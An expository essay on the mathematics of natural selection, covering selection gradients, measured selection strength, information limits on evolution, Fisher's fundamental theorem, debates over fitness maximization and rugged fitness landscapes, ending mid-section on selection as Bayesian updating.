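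Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, introduced the standard way to separate such effects. It fits relative fitness to several traits at once:

w = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + error

Each β is a selection gradient, the change in relative fitness per unit of one trait when the other measured traits stay the same. The differential for trait 1 is then

S₁ = β₁Var(z₁) + β₂Cov(z₁, z₂)

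where the two terms are direct selection on the trait and indirect selection through its partner. If the wolves' traits are in standard deviations and have a correlation of 0.5, and the gradients are 0.3 for leg length and 0 for weight, the differentials are 0.3 and 0.15. All of the selection on weight is indirect. Weight can still evolve if the two traits share genes. The breeder's equation for several traits is Δz̄ = Gβ, where G is a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances, so a population may not evolve in the direction that the gradients favour most.

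Lande and Arnold tried the method on house sparrows that Hermon Bumpus had collected after a winter storm in the 1890s, and on bugs that Arnold found on the shores of Lake Michigan after another storm. Svensson reports standardized gradients from −0.27 to −0.52 for size in the sparrows, which means smaller birds survived better. In the bugs, the gradients ranged from −0.74 for wing length to 0.58 for the thorax. Such strong selection surprised biologists, many of whom had thought selection was too weak to measure in the wild.

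Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) point out that the method separates the effects of measured traits only. Male widowbirds with long tails might attract more mates because of their tails, or because healthy males both grow long tails and attract mates. In 1982, Malte Andersson tested this by cutting some males' tails and gluing extra length onto others, and found that longer tails increased mating success.

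Alan Grafen objected in 1988 that gradients measure selection in progress, while most biologists want to know what a trait is for. For example, a vital organ that is already the best possible size has a gradient of zero. Svensson replies that the method can also estimate how fitness curves around the mean, so it can detect that individuals with larger or smaller organs do worse. This estimate works only if the population still contains enough individuals with unusual organ sizes to compare, so experiments like Andersson's are hard to replace.

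### How strong selection is in nature

*Synthetic analyses of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues, 2012) reviewed more than 4,500 estimates of selection from over 140 field studies. Ignoring sign, the median gradient was about 0.16, so a difference of one standard deviation in a typical trait went with a 16% difference in relative fitness. A long tail of estimates exceeded 0.5. Selection tended to favour larger bodies and earlier breeding or flowering. Selection through mating success and number of offspring was stronger than selection through survival.

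For a single trait, the standardized gradient equals the selection intensity, so a breeder who keeps the top 20% selects nearly nine times as strongly as the median estimate of 0.16. Even a gradient of 0.16, with a heritability of 0.3, would shift the mean by one standard deviation in about 21 generations if nothing else interfered.

The true figure is probably lower. Small samples produce nonzero slopes by chance, and averaging absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling out. If every true gradient were zero and the standard error were 0.2, the estimates would still average 0.16 in absolute value. Svensson cites an analysis of a small set of repeated studies that put the mean as low as 0.05 after correcting for sampling error. At that strength, the same shift would take about 67 generations. *Are heritability and selection related to population size in nature?*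 found no relationship between population size and the strength of selection.

Kingsolver and colleagues also found that gradients and differentials were usually similar, which suggests that indirect selection is modest. But researchers often avoid measuring strongly correlated traits, because these make gradients hard to estimate, so indirect selection may be stronger than the surveys suggest. More surprisingly, for traits other than body size, stabilizing selection, which favours average values over extremes, was no more common in the estimates than disruptive selection, which favours both extremes. Theory suggests that stabilizing selection should be common, since most populations should already be close to a local optimum. Kingsolver and colleagues suggest that the samples may have contained too few extreme individuals to detect it.

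### Selection pressure in evolutionary computation

Programmers who evolve solutions to a problem can set the strength of selection directly. In truncation selection, the program keeps the top share of the population, as the breeder in the table does. In tournament selection, it repeatedly draws k members at random and makes the best of them a parent. For normally distributed scores, the intensity is 0.56 with tournaments of two, 1.16 with tournaments of five, and 1.42 with tournaments of eight. Tournaments of eight therefore select about as strongly as keeping the top 20%.

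In 1991, David Goldberg and Kalyanmoy Deb compared selection methods by their takeover time, the number of rounds it takes copies of the best member to fill the population when there is no mutation or recombination. In a tournament of k members, another member can win only if no copy of the best one is drawn, so if the others make up a share s of the population, their expected share in the next round is sᵏ. In a population of 1,000 with one best member, the expected number of others falls below one after 13 rounds with tournaments of two, but after only five with tournaments of eight. This calculation ignores chance. With tournaments of two, the best member has a 13.5% chance of never being drawn in the first round, and so leaving no copies.

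Stronger selection brings faster gains at first because the parents are better, but it uses up variation sooner. Suppose a program evolves 1,000 random 20-digit binary strings by recombination alone. Keeping the best 200 raises the mean number of ones to about 13.1 and almost certainly preserves at least one 1 at every position. Keeping only the best two is much faster at first, since they typically have about 17 and 16 ones. But their three and four zeros are in random positions, so there is a 51% chance that both strings have a zero at the same position, in which case none of their descendants can have 20 ones.

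Mutation can restore the missing digit, but it also damages good strings, so programmers have to balance these effects. The (1+1) algorithm is an extreme case because it keeps only one string, which leaves no variation for selection to use up.

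## How fast selection can accumulate information

Selection intensity measures how strict selection is in one generation. It doesn't measure how much of a genome selection has shaped after thousands of generations in which mutation and chance also changed it. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can store up to 6 billion bits, but much of the sequence is to some degree random. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, ask how much information selection can put into a genome and how much it can keep there.

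Their measure compares how a population evolves with selection to how it would evolve without it. Repeating the evolution many times with selection would give one distribution of outcomes, and repeating it with all variants equally fit, but the same mutation rate and population size, would give another. The accumulated information, D, is the KL divergence of the first distribution from the second.

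If selection always puts particular letters at ten positions in a DNA sequence and leaves the rest random, it has accumulated 20 bits. Making a letter somewhat more likely at one position can add a fraction of a bit. Unlike functional information, which applies to a single outcome, this measure applies to the whole distribution of outcomes, so one lucky run doesn't count as accumulated information.

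The information that selection accumulates, D, can be measured in the makeup of the whole population (X), the genotype of one randomly drawn member (G), or that member's observable traits (Z). Hledík and colleagues show that D(X) ≥ D(G) ≥ D(Z), so an upper limit on D(X) also applies to the other two. Selection can shape traits only through genotypes, and some of its effect on genotypes may not show in the traits.

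### About one bit per generation

Motoo Kimura estimated how fast selection can accumulate information in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He started from a result by J. B. S. Haldane, which *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) recounts. Haldane found that replacing one version of a gene with a better one takes the same total number of selective deaths whether selection is strong or weak, because under stronger selection more individuals die in each generation but the replacement takes fewer generations.

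Suppose the better version starts at frequency p in a very large population. In each generation, the population loses some fitness because some members still carry the worse version. This loss is called the load, and it adds up to ln(1/p) over the whole replacement. Without selection, the better version would have taken over with probability p, so its success counts as a gain of log₂(1/p) bits. For a version that starts in one member in 1,000, the total load is 6.9 and the gain is 10 bits, or 0.69 units of load per bit. Kimura put the load at 0.199 per generation, which corresponds to 0.29 bits per generation, and estimated that about 100 million bits had accumulated since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

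Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit from 1995 on information expressed in traits. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species in which half have blue eyes and half brown. If each pair has n offspring on average, the limit is about log₂(n/2) bits per generation, so 16 offspring per pair allow 3 bits. This limit applies to all the traits under selection combined. Worden infers that because the human brain grew rapidly for only about 2 million years, its design can differ from that of other primates' brains by at most a few percent.

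### How recombination raises the rate

In 1999, David MacKay studied a population whose genomes are strings of G binary digits, with fitness equal to the number of ones. In each generation, the fittest half of the offspring become parents. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation, but with recombination it gains on the order of √G bits. For a genome of 100 million digits, that is about 10,000 bits per generation.

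MacKay counted good digits as bits, but the KL measure leads to the same conclusion. For example, if the breeder keeps the top fifth of a very large population of random 20-digit strings, each round of selection is worth log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The table compares offspring that copy one survivor with offspring that draw each digit from a randomly chosen survivor.

| Rounds of selection | Bits, copying | Bits, recombination |
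|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 11.9 |

Recombination loses information at first because it breaks up some of the combinations the breeder has just selected. But it also restores variation, which lets later rounds of selection gain more information, and by the third round the total is well above what three rounds of discarding alone could supply. With MacKay's cutoff and thorough mixing, a very large population could get nearly all of 100 million digits right in about 20,000 generations, an average of 5,000 bits per generation.

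Worden objects that no real organism has additive fitness. The enzymes in a chain of reactions must all work, so their contributions at least multiply, and an eye missing one crucial part may be useless. Hledík and colleagues also found high rates of information per unit of selection in a model where the effects of genes multiply, so multiplication alone doesn't restore the old limit. The dependence between parts is a more serious objection, because selection favors a mutation only weakly if it helps just when other rare mutations are present.

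Worden also imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits, acquired in ten stages of 4 bits. Each stage raises fitness by 2% and takes about 130 generations to spread, so the organ takes about 1,300 generations to evolve, at a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to speed up the spread, but sex can shorten the total time without speeding up any single stage. If the stages don't depend on one another, all ten can spread at once in different members of the population, and recombination brings them together. The calculation therefore holds only for stages that have to come in sequence.

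### The limit for finite populations

Hledík and colleagues' bound covers populations of any size, with or without recombination. Let X be the makeup of the population now and X′ its makeup one generation later. The KL divergence for the pair can be split in two ways:

D(X) + D(X′|X) = D(X′) + D(X|X′)

Here D(X′|X) is the divergence that one generation of selection adds, given the population it starts from. D(X|X′) is how much selection changes the probabilities of the earlier populations that could have led to a given later one. Because this last term can't be negative, dropping it gives an upper limit on the gain:

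D(X′) − D(X) ≤ D(X′|X)

The right-hand side depends on how parents are chosen. Without selection, the probability that a parent has genotype g is that genotype's frequency, x_g. With selection, it is x_g w_g, where w_g is the genotype's relative fitness. The KL divergence between these two ways of choosing a parent is the cost of selection:

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

A population of N offspring with one parent each requires N such choices. They are independent, so their divergences add up to NC, or 2NC if each offspring has two selected parents. Mutation and recombination work the same way with and without selection, so they add nothing. The gain per generation is therefore at most

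ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

where k is 1 or 2 and ⟨C⟩ is the average cost over the states the population might be in. Control theorists use D(X′|X) too, as the cost of steering a random process away from its natural course.

For a breeder who keeps the top fifth, C is 2.3 bits, which is the maximum gain under the older arguments. The new limit is N or 2N times as high. It also implies that MacKay's rates need large populations. C is only 1 bit when the breeder keeps the top half, so gaining 5,000 bits per generation takes thousands of animals.

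*Genetic information and biological optimization* (Hledík, 2024) shows that Worden was wrong to claim that the 1995 limit also holds in finite populations. Worden's measure compares the population with an even spread over all possible genotypes, but a finite population loses variety by chance, so the measure can rise without selection. The strict limit does hold if genotype frequencies change without randomness and there is no recombination.

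### Why weak selection is more efficient

A population can come close to the new limit only if selection on each gene is weak. Suppose a better version of a gene appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. By chance alone, it would have a 1% probability of eventually taking over. A breeder can make this certain by letting only that member reproduce. Raising the probability from 1% to 100% accumulates log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, of information. The cost of selection is also 6.6 bits, for which the limit would have allowed 664 bits of information. Selection dictated all 100 choices of parent, but nearly all of that control served only to complete the takeover in a single generation, and this speed makes no difference to the final state.

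If the better version has an advantage of only 0.1%, its chance of taking over rises from 1% to about 1.1%, a gain of 0.00007 bits. The cost, added over all generations, is about 0.0000007, so each unit of cost yields close to 100 bits. Most of the change in the gene's frequency is random, and the cost comes only from the slight bias that selection adds. Both the gain and the cost grow with the square of the advantage while the advantage is small, so their ratio stays near N.

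A gain of 0.00007 bits is useless by itself. The efficiency matters for traits such as height, where thousands of genes each contribute a little.

### Mutation, drift and the error threshold

Selection also has to maintain the information it has accumulated. Once good versions of genes outnumber bad ones, random mutation damages more than it repairs. In a small population, drift (random changes in frequency) can also make a bad version replace all the others. Eventually these losses balance the gains and the information stops growing. Maintaining it still requires some individuals to leave fewer offspring than others in every generation.

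In 1971, Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit how long a precisely specified genome can be. If each of L digits changes with probability u, an offspring has no errors with probability (1 − u)ᴸ, or roughly e⁻ᵘᴸ. A breeder who discards half the offspring can keep a population of identical, perfect genomes only if at least half are copied without error, so L can't exceed about 0.69/u. With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 69 digits. *Hypercycle* describes the resulting puzzle about the origin of life as Eigen's paradox. Accurate copying needs complex machinery, but the instructions for that machinery are too long to survive inaccurate copying.

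The mutation rate at which selection can no longer maintain the fittest genotype is called the error threshold. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains it with two genotypes. In one example, the fitter genotype leaves three offspring and the other leaves two, but the fitter one loses twice the share of its offspring to mutation. When the shares are 50% and 25%, each genotype leaves 1.5 accurate copies. At any higher mutation rate, the less fit genotype wins because it tolerates mutation better. The population dies out only when the second genotype also leaves less than one accurate copy, which happens when it loses more than 50% of its offspring to mutation. The threshold is sharp only if mutation never recreates the fitter genotype.

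Recombination allows a population to keep far more information than Eigen's limit suggests, although not in the form of a perfect genome. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines a prisoner, Alice, who breeds fruit flies to send a message to Bob. She releases the flies, and Bob catches one and reads its genome. The length of the longest message Alice can send this way measures how much information selection can maintain. Without sex, the maximum is of the order of log(N)/u. With thorough recombination, a large population and a very long genome, it is about 0.11/u².

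At an error rate of 1%, that is about 1,150 bits instead of 69. In a genome of 100,000 digits, each digit would match Alice's choice only about 56% of the time, but Bob could decode the message from the overall pattern, as engineers do with error-correcting codes.

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky argued that every harmful mutation must eventually cause one death. Assuming about one bit of selection per generation and an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per letter, he calculated that mammals could maintain at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. When he later simulated a sexual population, the results did not match this limit. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the maintainable information grew with 1/u², as in Watkins's analysis. Yudkowsky then added a note advising readers not to cite the calculation.

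Hledík and colleagues calculated how much information selection can maintain for a given cost of selection. For a single gene with two versions and a mutation rate of μ, very strong selection maintains about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost per generation, while weak selection maintains up to N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)].

To test whether this efficiency holds when many genes evolve together, Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 freely recombining genes. Each good version of a gene multiplied fitness by 1.01, and each gene mutated with a probability of 0.0005 per generation. Each genome started with about 500 good versions. After letting the population settle for 5,000 generations, they recorded it for another 200,000 and compared the number of good versions per genome with the number expected without selection.

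The population maintained 88 bits at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. Even multiplied by the 80 choices of parent in each generation, the cost is only about 0.1 bits. Each gene held 0.088 bits, equivalent to having the good version about 67% of the time. The population maintained 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the 74,000 given by the weak-selection formula and about 50 times what strong selection would achieve.

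The advantage disappears if selection is too strong. In simulations with 10,000 genes, the genes began to interfere with each other when the cost of selection reached around 0.1 bits per generation. A good version of one gene could vanish because it shared a genome with bad versions of others. Extremely strong selection maintained less information than moderate selection, and at any given cost, populations without recombination maintained less than those with it. Nobody has yet proved a general limit on maintenance like the one on accumulation.

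### Information about what?

The accumulation limit is very high. With an effective population of 10,000, two selected parents per offspring and a cost of 0.03 bits, it allows 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could specify 10% of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

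The limit also doesn't account for whether mutation can supply the improvements. In Peck and Waxman's example, a genome of interacting letters stops improving after about 17 helpful mutations, no matter how much more selection the population could sustain.

The bits also don't measure how good an organism is at anything in particular. Kimura took the 100 million bits to represent the improved organization of higher animals since the Cambrian, but the calculation measures only how improbable the changes would have been without selection. If Alice bred a railway timetable into her flies, it would count for as many bits as an equally improbable improvement to their wings, but it would help the flies only in a cell where Alice decides which of them breed.

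Fitness can also change after the information has accumulated. If the bad version of every gene in the simulated population became the good one, the population would still have its 88 bits but would be less fit than a population with random genes.

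## Whether natural selection maximizes anything

Although accumulated information need not make organisms fitter, ecology textbooks often assume that natural selection maximizes fitness, and many ecologists build their models on that assumption. Most population geneticists, who study how gene frequencies change, doubt that anyone can justify it, as Birch explains in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016). Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

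1. Inherited variants that leave more offspring than average become more common.
2. The population's mean fitness therefore rises.
3. It keeps rising until the population reaches a peak, where no small change would raise it further.
4. The population has enough time to reach the peak.
5. Organisms at the peak have the traits that maximize their own fitness, so they behave as if that were their goal.

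The first step is true almost by definition, except that chance can dominate in small populations. The other steps can fail separately. For example, a population's mean fitness might rise reliably but stop short of the maximum, or it might reach the maximum while most members have inferior traits. In *Fitness Maximization*, Birch (2017) distinguishes four principles of this kind and argues that none entails any other.

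### Fisher's fundamental theorem

In 1930, the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics.

The simplest case follows from Price's equation, with fitness itself as the trait. Fitness here has to mean the actual number of offspring, W, because fitness relative to the population average always averages 1. Suppose an asexual population contains several types, and type i has a share qᵢ and always leaves Wᵢ offspring. Its share of the next generation is qᵢWᵢ/W̄, so mean fitness changes by

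ΔW̄ = Σ (qᵢWᵢ/W̄)Wᵢ − W̄ = Var(W)/W̄

If half the population leaves one offspring each and the other half leaves three, the mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean rises by ½, which is the variance divided by the mean. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) points out that this division makes Fisher's wording wrong for fitness counted per generation. His wording is correct for continuous growth rates, which he had in mind.

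Early readers, including the geneticist Sewall Wright, thought the theorem described the total change in mean fitness. This suited Wright's picture of a fitness landscape, in which height represents fitness and selection pushes populations uphill. The calculation above fits this picture only because it assumes that each type always leaves the same number of offspring.

### How selection can lower mean fitness

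That assumption fails in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose animals meet in random pairs, and each animal either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave three offspring each, and two defectors leave one each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves five and the cooperator none. If a share x of the population cooperates, the average numbers of offspring are

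cooperators: 3x

defectors: 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

whole population: 1 + 3x − x²

Defectors always leave 1 + x more offspring than cooperators, so they spread from any starting point. As they spread, the population's average number of offspring falls. The table starts with half the animals cooperating and assumes that offspring behave like their parents.

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Average number of offspring |
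|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 33% | 1.89 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 6% | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1% | 1.03 |

The average approaches 1, its lowest possible value in this game, even though selection is the only process changing the population. Each defector is doing the best it can given what the others do, because a lone cooperator among defectors would leave no offspring. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

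The average falls because the interests of cooperators and defectors conflict. If a cooperator and a defector shared their five offspring equally, 2.5 each, the population average would still be 1 + 3x − x². But cooperators would have more offspring than defectors at every frequency, so selection would raise the average from 2.25 to 3.

When fitness depends on how common each type is, which biologists call frequency dependence, selection can keep a population from settling into a stable mix of types. In some lizards, each of three kinds of male outcompetes one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors, and each kind becomes common in turn. If such a population returns to an earlier mix, any quantity that depends only on the mix returns to its earlier value, so it can't have risen the whole time.

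### What the theorem does prove

Fisher knew that mean fitness could fall, and published an example in 1941. In 1972, George Price proposed a reading of Fisher's theorem that is consistent with such falls, and Warren Ewens brought it to wider attention in 1989. On this reading, the theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that comes from shifts in gene frequencies, with each gene's effect on fitness held at its old value.

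In the first generation of the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperators' share drops from a half to a third. If cooperators still left 1.5 offspring on average and defectors 3, the population's average would rise from 2.25 to 2.5. This 0.25 gain equals the variance in fitness, 0.5625, divided by the mean, as the theorem requires. But the spread of defectors also reduces the cooperators' average to 1 and the defectors' to 2.33, which lowers the population's average by 0.61, for a total change of −0.36.

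In sexual species, parents pass on genes rather than whole genotypes, so the theorem uses each gene's average effect, β. For a genotype with gene versions i and j, one writes

Wᵢⱼ = βᵢ + βⱼ + error

and chooses the β values that make the squared errors as small as possible, weighted by how common each genotype is. The variance of the fitted part, βᵢ + βⱼ, is the additive genetic variance, σ²_A. If the frequency of version i changes from pᵢ to pᵢ′, the theorem states that

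2 Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)βᵢ = σ²_A/W̄

The sickle-cell gene shows why only the additive part of the variance in fitness counts. One copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause severe anaemia. Suppose fitness is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.1 with two. With random mating, the sickle version settles at a frequency of 10%. People still differ in fitness, but the average fitness of carriers, counting each person once per copy, is now 0.91 for both versions of the gene. Neither version has an advantage, so the additive variance is zero and the frequencies stop changing.

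Biologists still disagree about whether selection causes only the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher's fundamental theorem describes. Fisher attributed the rest to deterioration of the environment. *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) explains that a population's growth rate has to stay close to zero in the long run, so something must usually cancel the gains from selection, most often competitors that are also improving. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) keeps Fisher's division, in which selection directly changes gene frequencies and a changed context alters the genes' average effects. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015) concludes that natural selection can only improve fitness.

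Birch objects that selection often causes the other part as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection makes defectors more common, which lowers everybody's fitness even though nothing outside the population changes. Fisher's defenders count the other animals as part of the environment, but then selection can't act without changing the environment. A claim about what selection would do in a constant environment therefore has almost no bearing on such cases.

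This objection seems right, and some defenders of the theorem come close to accepting it. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* treats the theorem as suggesting two definitions, one of fitness and one of "due to natural selection", which give a powerful result if one adopts both. It also calls Fisher's identification of additive variance with the effect of selection "not quite right". Ewens offers a more modest use for the theorem. The part of the change in mean fitness that it describes, unlike the total change, can be calculated without knowing who mates with whom.

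### When mean fitness does rise

Mean fitness rises reliably if the relevant differences come from a single gene, mating is random, genotypes differ only in survival, and fitness doesn't depend on frequency. The stable resting points are then peaks of mean fitness. In the sickle-cell example, the highest mean fitness possible under random mating is 0.91. But at that maximum, 81% of people have no protection against malaria and 1% have severe anaemia, so the fifth step of the argument fails even though the second and third hold.

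Mean fitness can also fall when it depends on two genes. In 1964, Patrick Moran constructed a two-gene model in which this happens and the population settles far from any peak. The mean falls because recombination breaks up good combinations of genes. Suppose organisms with one copy of each gene have a fitness of 1 if they carry the combination AB or ab, and ½ if they carry Ab or aB. A population made up equally of AB and ab has a mean fitness of 1. After one round of random mating with free recombination, a quarter of the offspring have a bad combination, and the mean falls to 0.875.

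Some theorists have looked for a different quantity that selection increases. *Natural selection maximizes Fisher information* (2009) re-expresses the theorem's partial change as information that genes capture about the environment, but this is still not the total change. *The invariance and non-decreasing expectation of an evolutionary path characteristic* (2025) studies games in which chance also affects who reproduces. It confirms that mean fitness can fall in these games and proposes a replacement whose expected value never falls when selection is weak. Like the share of defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, which also never falls, such a quantity can help track the course of evolution without measuring how well the organisms do.

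Another current dispute concerns energy. Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine (2026) argue in *Reply to Burger et al* that selection favours organisms that acquire and spend as much power as their circumstances allow. They describe the opposing view as holding that individuals of all persisting species have equal energetic fitness, because otherwise some of the species would have died out. The two views conflict less than they appear to. Species that persist must on average replace themselves, as Fisher's argument about growth rates implies, but selection for power can still be strong within each species.

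### Organisms as maximizing agents

Ecologists can often work without assuming that mean fitness rises. They assume instead that each organism does the best it can with the options it has, and calculate what that would be. In Geoffrey Parker's work on dung flies, a male that mates for longer fertilizes more of a female's eggs, but each extra minute adds less and delays the search for the next female. Parker calculated that mating for 41 minutes would fertilize the most eggs per hour, and males mated for about 36.

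In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of explaining every trait as an adaptation, which critics call adaptationism. They compared many traits to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering spaces left over where its arches meet under a dome. These spaces are a by-product of the arches, though the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists tend to invent another, and rarely consider chance, by-products or limits on how a body can develop.

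Parker and John Maynard Smith defended optimality models against such criticism in 1990. They argued that the models test ideas about the constraints and trade-offs an organism faces, and aren't meant to show that selection produces optimal results. This is a good answer to the charge of storytelling, because a prediction of 41 minutes can turn out wrong. But it also concedes part of the criticism, since if the flies had mated for ten minutes, the modeller would have looked for a missing constraint and kept the assumption that they were maximizing something.

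Alan Grafen's "formal Darwinism" project tries to justify that assumption mathematically. It applies Price's equation to any score that offspring inherit by averaging their parents' contributions, such as the frequency of a gene within an individual. It also borrows from economics the idea of an agent choosing the best option from a feasible set. Two concepts connect these. There is "scope for selection" if some possible score of this kind would be expected to change in the next generation, and "potential for positive selection" if selection would favour some feasible trait that might be introduced. Grafen proved four links:

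- If every organism has the best feasible trait, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all fall short equally, there is potential but no scope.
- If they differ in how well they do, there is scope, and every gene's frequency changes by its covariance with relative fitness.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every organism has the best feasible trait.

The proofs assume no mutation and that all individuals face the same problem. The original version also excluded social interactions. Grafen later allowed these by replacing an organism's own fitness with its inclusive fitness, which also counts its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely they are related. Frequency dependence is harder to include. One proposal treats the population's current makeup as part of the environment, so that defecting is optimal in the prisoner's dilemma even though everyone is worse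 off when all defect.

Birch argues that the links don't connect optimal traits with population equilibria. The sickle-cell population is at a stable equilibrium, yet there is still scope for selection because people differ in fitness. Conversely, if everyone had exactly one copy of the sickle gene, all would have the best feasible trait and there would be neither scope nor potential for selection. But that population would not be at equilibrium, because after one generation of random mating only half would still have one copy. The links also don't show that populations move towards the optimum.

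Grafen himself has drawn attention to such cases. In *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), he emphasizes that the biologist's idea of fitness maximization doesn't correspond to a function that rises as a population evolves. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore no objection to the links. But to assume that a real animal is near its optimum, an ecologist needs to know where evolution leads, and the links don't show that.

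Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory" describes where a population's evolution ends up. The population may stop for a while at a point fixed by its genetics, as in the sickle-cell case, until a mutation lets it move on, such as one that would protect against malaria without causing anaemia. The last stop is a Nash equilibrium, where no feasible change of behaviour would benefit an individual. A population gets there only if suitable mutations occur and the environment stays the same for long enough, which can't be determined from theory alone.

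Birch therefore suggests that biologists start with a trait that turns out to be close to optimal, ask which special conditions made that possible, and test whether those conditions held. The philosopher Samir Okasha reaches a similar conclusion in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. According to Wilson's review, Okasha argues that biologists must justify adaptationism with evidence about particular traits, because no theory shows that selection generally maximizes fitness.

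Defenders mostly claim less than perfect optimality. *The purpose of adaptation* (2017) treats Fisher's theorem as the basis for expecting organisms to look as if fitness were their purpose, whether or not they fully achieve it. *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (2026) calls this an "incredibly useful approximation" and credits it with testable predictions about sex ratios, parasites and signals between parents and offspring. The paper replies to Fromhage and colleagues, who argue that inclusive fitness often mispredicts behaviour and can't explain the sterile workers of termites. Successful predictions support the approximation for the traits researchers have tested, and Okasha asks for this kind of support.

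Okasha also argues, in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022), that it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent only if its traits evolved to serve a single overall goal. This condition usually holds, but not always. Some male fruit flies carry genes on the X chromosome that destroy all sperm with a Y chromosome. The genes spread because they get into a larger share of the surviving sperm, even though the fly produces far fewer sperm. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep, but most of the ant's other behaviour still serves the ant.

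Wilson replies that people also have conflicting goals and are still agents, so unity of purpose must be a matter of degree. That makes it hard to say exactly when a biologist should stop talking about the fly's goals and start talking about the gene's. Okasha's examples still show where the analogy gives wrong predictions, since someone who assumed that the fly maximizes its offspring would not expect it to destroy half its sperm.

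### Peaks that are out of reach

Even with constant fitness and no recombination, a population may stop at a low peak. The usual concern is rugged landscapes, which have many peaks because a mutation that helps one genotype may harm another. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes a bacterial enzyme that five mutations make far more effective against an antibiotic. Of the 120 possible orders for these mutations, only 18 improve resistance at every step. But ruggedness is a poor guide to how hard the best peaks are to reach. The landscape of another bacterial enzyme has many peaks, yet uphill paths lead to the high ones from a very large shared region. A population starting in that region may still take a different path to a lower peak.

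Kaznatcheev, in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), disputes the fourth step of the argument, that a population has time to reach a peak. The simplest model treats the population as a single genotype that adopts one helpful mutation at a time. In one version, it always adopts the available mutation that increases fitness the most.

Kaznatcheev built landscapes with a single peak on which this process takes an enormous number of steps. A short uphill path exists from every genotype, but the population misses it because the best next mutation leads elsewhere. In an example with six genes, the peak is two helpful mutations away, and the population takes 14 steps to get there. With 2n genes, it takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 steps, which is about 2.3 billion billion for 120 genes.

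A better rule for choosing mutations would find the short path on these landscapes, but it wouldn't help on some others. In the NK model, a standard model of rugged landscapes, each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and on those of K other genes. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) proves that even with K = 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. It also proves that finding a local peak in this model is PLS-complete. If PLS-complete problems have no fast algorithm, as theorists conjecture, then no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on all such landscapes, even if it sometimes moves downhill or jumps.

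A population on such a landscape can keep getting fitter indefinitely. Kaznatcheev shows that the gains available from nearby mutations must then shrink slowly, as a power law rather than exponentially. Long-running experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* have found a similar pattern, with fitness still rising after tens of thousands of generations. This is weak evidence that the bacteria are on such a landscape, because slow gains can have other causes. Some genes, however, appear to have reached a peak. When researchers tested 981 single mutations in a yeast gene, none improved fitness over the ordinary version.

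Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, reach a related result about how long evolution takes to find new biological functions. On many landscapes, this time grows exponentially with the length of the genetic sequence, even if selection favours changes towards the target from a wide region around it. These results concern mathematical landscapes, and Srivastava and colleagues caution that nobody knows whether hard landscapes like Kaznatcheev's are common in nature, or exist there at all. They also consider the models of evolution involved gross oversimplifications.

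## Whether natural selection and learning are the same process

Natural selection can resemble learning even where it fails to maximize fitness. A population that adapts to a dry climate has in some sense gained information about that climate, and equations for how populations change match several equations from statistics and machine learning. Some of these matches are exact, but each covers only part of what a population does.

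### Selection as Bayesian updating

Suppose someone holds one of two coins. Coin A lands heads three times in four, and coin B lands heads one time in four. The holder thinks there is a 20% chance that it is coin A, tosses it and gets heads. By Bayes's rule, the probability of coin A is now

(0.2 × 0.75) / (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.43

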